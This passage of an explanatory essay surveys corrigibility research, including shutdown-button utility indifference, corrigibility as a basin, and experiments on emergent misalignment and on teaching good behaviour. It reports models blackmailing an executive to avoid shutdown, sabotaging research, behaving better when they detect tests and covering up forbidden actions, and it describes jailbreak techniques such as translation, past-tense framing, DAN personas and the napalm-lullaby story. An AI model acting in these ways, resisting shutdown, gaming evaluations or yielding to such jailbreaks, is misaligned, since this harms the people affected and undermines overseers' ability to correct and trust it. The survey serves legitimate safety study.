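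*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement that MIRI published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, points out that even the right reward for shutting down becomes wrong when the agent's prospects change. If the coffee machine starts to fail and the chance of coffee drops to a half, the agent expects 0.5 from carrying on and 1 from shutting down, so it now wants someone to press the button.

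The 2015 paper therefore examined a payment that adjusts itself, using a technique called utility indifference that one of its authors, Stuart Armstrong, had devised. Let *U*<sub>N</sub> be the agent's score for its normal task, *U*<sub>S</sub> its score for shutting down properly, and *a* the action it takes before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. If nobody presses it, the agent gets *U*<sub>N</sub>. If somebody does, the agent gets *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*), where

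$$f(a)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};\,a]-E[U_S\mid\text{press};\,a]$$

The first term adds the score the agent would have expected without the press, and the second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button. It shuts down when the button is pressed, and it won't give up any expected score merely to change the chance of a press.

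But until someone presses the button, the agent plans exactly as if nobody ever will. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It won't make even a tiny effort to have the machines stop on a shutdown command, because *f* fully compensates it for any utility it would lose after a press by leaving that code out.

It also has a reason to get the button pressed when things go badly. Suppose it will earn 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent values a plan by what happens when the button isn't pressed, which would now be only when the coin lands heads. It therefore values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. With more at stake, it might take wild gambles and arrange to shut down whenever they failed.

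Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. The building-site problem seemed harder because it comes from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent. They found no formula that met all their conditions, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

### How much the failure shows

MIRI has relied heavily on this work. Raemon, who helped with the book's website, recalled in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) that an earlier draft had called the technical intuitions from it the real reason MIRI was especially confident that the problem is hard. Christiano had already objected in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that MIRI's failure "is not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable. He wrote that MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established research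 fields routinely solve.

MIRI partly concedes the point. It held workshops with several mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody had a really good idea. But *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* acknowledges that the workshops did not exhaust the possibilities, and that far more effort has gone into string theory.

A later paper, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a formal solution for the off-switch game, a toy model in which a person can switch off a robot. The agent has five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the switch within their reach, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The scores are ranked in strict order of priority, so no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. This weakens the argument from MIRI's failure, since a formula now exists for at least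 one toy model. But it is little evidence about whether gradient descent would find such an arrangement in a neural network, and five ranked scores are not obviously a simple core.

### Christiano's basin

Christiano had proposed a way to avoid this balancing act in a 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*. His agent would try to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences, one action at a time. People who press the off button want their AI to turn off, so it would turn off. It wouldn't need a finely tuned reward for doing so, because it wouldn't be protecting a long-term goal.

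Such an agent will have an imperfect idea of what its overseer wants. But even a rough idea includes the overseer's wish for the agent to understand them better, so the agent will help correct its remaining errors. It will also prefer to build successors that share the overseer's preferences rather than its own distorted version of them. Christiano concluded that corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction", so developers need only get close enough for the agent to start helping. He compared the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam. This would make corrigibility an attractor in the sense that item 22 denies.

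The argument depends on the agent's motive. An agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values is outside the basin, since a slight difference in those values would make the two adversaries. Christiano granted that an AI that learns to be corrigible may fail in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility offers no protection against this. But he thought the basic judgements were easy to learn, because an AI doesn't need a detailed model of someone to predict that they would object to being misled. Yudkowsky suspected that this seems easy only to humans, and later called corrigibility a heavily reflective concept.

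In 2018 Yudkowsky named two main points of dispute with Christiano. One was whether gradient descent can reproduce an intended behaviour closely enough, without strange errors that a powerful intelligence could find. The other was whether there is a "simple scalable core to corrigibility" that researchers could find by looking for ways of thinking that seem corrigible in systems of modest ability. He granted that corrigibility probably has a core, and a shorter one than human values have, which largely gives up the description reading of item 22 for corrigibility. But he denied that training on human-labelled examples was likely to reach that core.

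Yudkowsky illustrated how something could be simple but hard to reach by imagining a superintelligence that believes 51 (3 × 17) is a prime number. It acts on the belief even at a loss and never reasons its way out of it, but is otherwise free to improve itself. He thought that a fairly simple design for such a mind exists, but that nobody would get it by training on examples of what would follow if 51 were prime. He expected deference to be similar. A person might learn to defer to aliens who eat babies, but would probably stop after becoming vastly more intelligent and rewriting their own mind.

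Christiano answered that some methods do keep working at larger scales. A good cryptography library takes a lot of work to build, but its users can then keep up with faster computers by choosing longer keys. He put the chance that alignment is like this at more than a third, and took Yudkowsky to put it below a tenth. Neither analogy can settle the matter, because they assume different things about the AI. The case of 51 assumes that reasoning pushes against deference, while Christiano assumes an agent with no other aim for its reasoning to serve.

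### Making it the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, based a proposal on that absence of other aims in *0. CAST* (2024), where CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target". Developers usually want an AI that is corrigible and also does something useful, such as curing cancer. Harms thinks this mixture is a mistake, because the goal of curing cancer gives the AI a reason to resist anyone who might stop it. An AI whose only goal is to help its "principal", the person in charge, find and fix its flaws has no other goal to protect. It would still cure cancer if the principal asked.

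Harms argues that corrigibility is much simpler than human values, so developers have less to convey correctly, and that they may be able to recover from a near miss. Unlike Christiano, he doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge automatically from satisfying people's short-term preferences, so developers would have to aim for it.

He also tried to write the goal as a formula, in which the AI maximises the principal's power. In a simplified form, power is

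$$E_{v,v'}\bigl[\,v(f(v',v))-v(f(v',v'))\,\bigr]$$

Here *v* and *v′* are sets of values drawn at random, and *f* is the AI's rule for choosing an outcome. The first slot in *f* holds what the person really values, and the second holds the values their actions express. The formula was meant to reward the AI for following the values people express.

In 2025 Harms reported that the formula instead leads to horrifying behavior. The AI can check whether the two slots match. If they don't, it obeys, which raises the first term. If they do, it makes the world as bad as possible by most people's values, which lowers the term that the formula subtracts. People's actions normally do express their values, so in practice the AI would do the latter. Harms now recommends keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale. The mistake doesn't refute the informal idea, but it is a reason not to judge a concept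 simple just because it is easy to describe in words.

Jeremy Gillen argued against the informal idea in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He compares developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They will soon fix every leak they can see, and then they can learn nothing more from the tests and need a theory of storms. Similarly, developers can train away each visible fault in an AI without knowing whether they have removed its cause. A willing AI is only of limited help, because it too can only guess how it will think after years of research and self-improvement.

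Gillen concludes that this route is nearly certain to fail. He imagined flaws that every test would miss and judged how likely each one was, and he admits that this method could exaggerate the risk. Harms nevertheless accepted much of the criticism. He wrote that the picture of a basin assumes an almost corrigible AI needs only a small change to become fully corrigible. Such an AI might instead need a different architecture, and a change that large could take it out of the basin.

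### The argument since 2025

MIRI's other supplement on the subject, *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, adds an argument that relies less on utility functions. Solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles that nobody foresaw, and a programmer's guardrail is one more obstacle. Training an AI to be both very capable and very corrigible is therefore likely to spoil at least one of the two. The supplement also warns that an AI may learn a brittle proxy for corrigibility, or may merely imitate corrigibility because it was trained on so much human text.

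MIRI sees an early sign of resistance to correction in a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences. A commenter on Raemon's post replied that follow-up research had found other models that don't behave this way, mostly for reasons other than a lack of ability. If intelligence itself produced the resistance, similarly able models ought to show it too. The commenter also cited a prediction on an Arbital page that an AI will by default look for ways to avoid shutdown once it understands that it is a program on a computer that people can turn off. The commenter argued that current models seem to understand this, but that their problems are mostly of other kinds.

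Others answered that a model which understood its position wouldn't attempt a hopeless escape, and that models often recognise when they are being tested. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that good behaviour in today's models is hardly evidence against MIRI's theory, so it is odd to treat bad behaviour as evidence for it.

Harms doesn't know whether the pull towards corrigibility is stronger than the pull away from it, and doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure. He thinks researchers will have to test this and hope that the result carries over to a superintelligence, though he would much prefer that nobody build one. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him in October 2025, there had been essentially no experiments on his proposal.

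## What do trained language models show about each half of the claim?

Researchers have run many more experiments on other parts of item 22, since they can retrain language models, look inside them and compare them with one another, but can't rerun human evolution. The results bear separately on the two halves of the claim, that general intelligence has a simple core and that alignment doesn't.

### Do AI abilities share a core?

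If general intelligence has a simple core, a model that improves at one kind of task should usually improve at others, and this does happen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was only slightly higher for benchmarks of the same type, such as two maths tests (0.79), than for benchmarks of different types (0.68).

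Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for a set of hard science questions down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models that score high on it are good at multi-step tasks such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. A colleague who was shown this component said "it's Claude", meaning Anthropic's family of models.

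Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but customers want models that do everything, so developers improve them all at once. Both explanations fit the same equation. If *x*<sub>ij</sub> is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, then

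$$x_{ij}=a_j\,g_i+e_{ij}$$

where *a*<sub>j</sub> is how strongly the benchmark depends on the common factor *g*, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is whatever is peculiar to that model and that benchmark. In the deep world, *g*<sub>i</sub> is the model's underlying ability. In the contingent world, it is how much its developer spent on data and computing across the board. Component analysis works only from the way scores vary together, and that is the same in both cases. The positive weights don't help either, since they follow automatically whenever all the benchmarks correlate positively with each other. The passage of time also raises the correlations. The data for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

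The contingent world resembles an older view held by the economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject with Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson thinks of a mind as a large collection of separate tools, which people or evolution had to develop more or less one by one, with no master insight that improves them all. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for a world like this, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is somewhat better evidence, though that training might also transfer well to other tasks. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they can't have trained on, but outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell what would be unusual.

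Even the deep world would not establish item 22's claim that general intelligence has a simple core. A single ability could underlie every score and still consist of an enormous store of learned material with no simple structure. The prediction that capabilities generalise further is about how far one model's abilities reach beyond its own training, and comparisons between models don't show that. The contingent world would weaken the prediction, because a system would then be good mainly at what its developers had worked on, but it would not make AI safe. Epoch sees no limit in principle to training on everything, and expects broad progress for as long as developers can pay for it.

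### A common factor for bad behaviour

The other half of the claim can be tested in a similar way. If nothing ties good behaviours together, damaging one should leave the rest intact. Jan Betley and colleagues found by accident in 2025 that damaging one may damage others too. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. It contained about 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code containing a security hole that the answer didn't mention. When asked about things unrelated to programming, the model, among other things, told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

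Betley's group named this emergent misalignment. On eight selected open-ended questions, the model gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When the requests in the training data explained that the same insecure code was for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The model had apparently learned something about the intentions behind the code.

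Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, looked for the cause inside smaller models, which they had fine-tuned on material such as subtly wrong medical advice or extreme-sports recommendations. As a model of the kind they studied processes text, it carries forward a long list of numbers, its activations (5,120 of them in one 14-billion-parameter model). The researchers averaged these activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

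$$v=\bar h_{\text{misaligned}}-\bar h_{\text{aligned}}$$

Adding *v* to the activations of a well-behaved model made it misbehave. Removing the part of the activations that lies along *v*, by replacing *h* with

$$h-\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}\,v$$

made a misaligned model behave well again. The directions from differently trained models were nearly the same, with cosine similarities above 0.8. This measure is 1 for two arrows pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles, and for two random directions in 5,120 dimensions it would typically be about 0.014. A direction from one model could also restore good behaviour in another that had learned from different data.

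A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and change in no other way. Soligo and colleagues produced such models by penalising any change in behaviour outside medicine, after mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. Without the penalty, training produced a general solution that also changed behaviour outside medicine. This solution fits the data better for a given size of change to the parameters and holds up better under small disturbances to them. Soligo and colleagues warn that these measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested the measures as predictions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule in search of a different solution, but found no strong run that fitted the narrow data as well and stayed better aligned overall.

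This looks like the simple core of alignment that item 22 rules out. Changing one compact quantity inside the model changes many kinds of behaviour together, and gradient descent produces that quantity without anyone intending it. In one respect the evidence is better than Epoch's, because the researchers changed the quantity and observed the effect on behaviour, while Epoch could only compare scores. Optimists can hope that the effect works in reverse, so that training a model to be good in a few ways makes it good in most others.

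But the experiments give less support to the idea that good behaviour is an attractor that a disturbed model returns to. Training on a few thousand examples of bad code moved a model away from good behaviour, and the bad behaviour proved to be the stable solution. The results suggest that a model has a compact representation of good and bad conduct, which counts against the description reading of item 22, but not that training moves it towards good conduct.

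### How general is the direction?

Later work has made the common factor look weaker. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the directions are similar when the training sets all consist of advice or ordinary chat. But the average similarity between a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and one fine-tuned on insecure code was −0.04. They also removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, which should have reduced its misaligned answers if the two models' misalignment shared a cause. The rate of misaligned answers instead rose from 4.48 to 15.28 percent, while removing the medical model's own direction cut it to 1.30 percent. These results conflict with those of Soligo and colleagues, who had counted insecure code among the datasets that share the direction. The groups used different models, which may explain the conflict.

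Li and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to similarity between the fine-tuning data and the questions the model is later asked. The closer the original model's activations on a question were to its activations on the fine-tuning data, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and how bad the answers were averaged −0.73. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as medical advice as computer code, roughly halved the effect. If the effects of fine-tuning spread this way, good behaviour taught in one setting should also weaken as situations become less similar to it. It would then be less likely to extend to situations that only a far more capable system would meet.

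Domingues and colleagues separately measured eight bad behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and anti-human sentiment, across eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often had very different mixtures of these behaviours. If a single factor explained everything, their mixtures should have been similar. A common factor could still explain part of the pattern, which is roughly what Epoch found for abilities.

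MIRI had already replied to the optimistic reading in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It calls the result minor good news and takes it as a sign that fairly weak AIs may be more useful than it had expected. It doubts that the direction points at real goodness, because the direction might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. MIRI cites Llama 2, an older model that refused to explain how to gut a fish, as an example of models misjudging what is acceptable. A superintelligence that pushed the world as far as it could along such a direction would probably not produce a good result.

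MIRI's second objection is that a system can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. A language model can take on many characters, and a little training can make it claim to have good values or bad ones. MIRI thinks the important question is what drives the mechanism that selects the character.

The steering experiments partly answer this second objection, because behaviour changes when researchers add or remove the direction, so it does more than represent a concept. But the experiments cover only short answers from models of at most 32 billion parameters, and don't show that those models, let alone far more capable ones, pursue anything over long periods. No experiment on present models can settle the first objection, because no present model can optimise the world hard enough for a slightly wrong direction to matter.

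### Teaching good behaviour

Anthropic has tested whether good behaviour spreads as readily as bad in its own models. Its Claude 4 models had done badly in a set of fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email reads messages showing that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and some models blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of fixing this in Claude Sonnet 4, which had misbehaved in 22 percent of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

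They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to the test, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data. They also tried training on conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. These conversations look much less like the test, yet they worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on them also did best in a broader automated audit, where training on test-like cases had not reduced misbehaviour.

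Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, helped too, especially when the researchers combined them with stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, the combination cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later trial-and-error training.

This is the best evidence so far that good behaviour can carry over to unfamiliar situations. It also fits the argument that a model which already understands human concepts needs only a short pointer to the right ones. But the pointer has to be good, since the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent when the researchers made the advice data without having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, which suggests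 that some of its good conduct belonged to a character, much as MIRI feared.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to have shown more than this. They worked mostly with small and mid-sized models, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. This is a serious gap because a far more capable system would probably go through much more trial-and-error training.

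A related experiment bears more directly on Yudkowsky's point that many goals fit the same training data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing how they were meant to behave, then on identical examples of good behaviour. The models ended up with different values depending on which documents they had been trained on. As Yudkowsky would expect, the examples alone did not determine the models' values. But the developers could influence those values through the documents, which he would not have taken for granted.

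Models can also score better on alignment tests when they detect that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent on Anthropic's existing tests for misalignment, but researchers suspected that it had recognised them as tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when they weakened the model's internal representation of being under evaluation, it misbehaved in roughly 8 percent of cases. This problem will probably get worse as models become more capable, since they should get better at distinguishing tests from real use.

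Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internals of models, was less hopeful. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and had tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Lindsey's view deserves weight because he has seen far more training runs than outsiders have, but he offers it as a general judgement rather than a measurement. It is also consistent with the earlier paper, which found that the obvious kind of training generalises poorly and that less obvious kinds do better, so good generalisation seems possible but not automatic.

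Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) nevertheless reports that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. This looks like the opposite of item 22's prediction, but developers put more work into both ability and alignment with each new model, so the two could rise together without any link between them. The benchmark correlations have the same weakness. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is also positive about current models, though he remains very worried about future systems. He says that choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want on long reflection and what a median human would want would be a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude.

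### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026), Jérémy Andréoletti argued that jailbreaks test alignment by default on the easiest possible case. "Don't help people do obvious serious harm" is a simple rule that appears throughout human writing. Raters don't reward recipes for nerve gas, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make models follow the rule. Yet people have bypassed it by translating requests into Zulu, putting them in the past tense or hiding them in data files, and when developers block one trick, somebody soon finds another. Andréoletti concludes that models understand the rule but have learned narrower habits of refusal.

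One commenter replied that a language model isn't a single agent. Some jailbreaks get it to play a different character, such as "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now"), and the helpful assistant may be as well aligned as ever while DAN is answering. Andréoletti responded that people need the whole system to be safe. On his reading, alignment by default predicts both that developers can easily train a good character and that this character will stay in charge. He thinks jailbreaks are strong evidence against the second prediction and weak evidence against the first.

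The same commenter pointed out that other jailbreaks work by lying. In a well-known example, a user claimed that a late grandmother used to sing the recipe for napalm as a lullaby. When a model believes the story and helps, the lie has worked only because the model cares to some extent about a grieving person. Another reader doubted that most jailbreaks work this way, since some are strings of gibberish that contain no false claim. Nobody in the discussion had measured how common each kind is.

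Jailbreaks show that learning a simple moral rule from plenty of data doesn't make a model follow it reliably. This is a problem for the strongest form of alignment by default, but less of one for Wentworth's original proposal, which he expected to fail more often than not. Jailbreaks are weaker evidence of how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it, because jailbreakers try many wordings and keep the few that work. A far more capable system would fall for fewer implausible stories. But if it searched widely for ways to reach a goal, it might find cases that its training in good behaviour had missed, even if nobody was trying to trick it.
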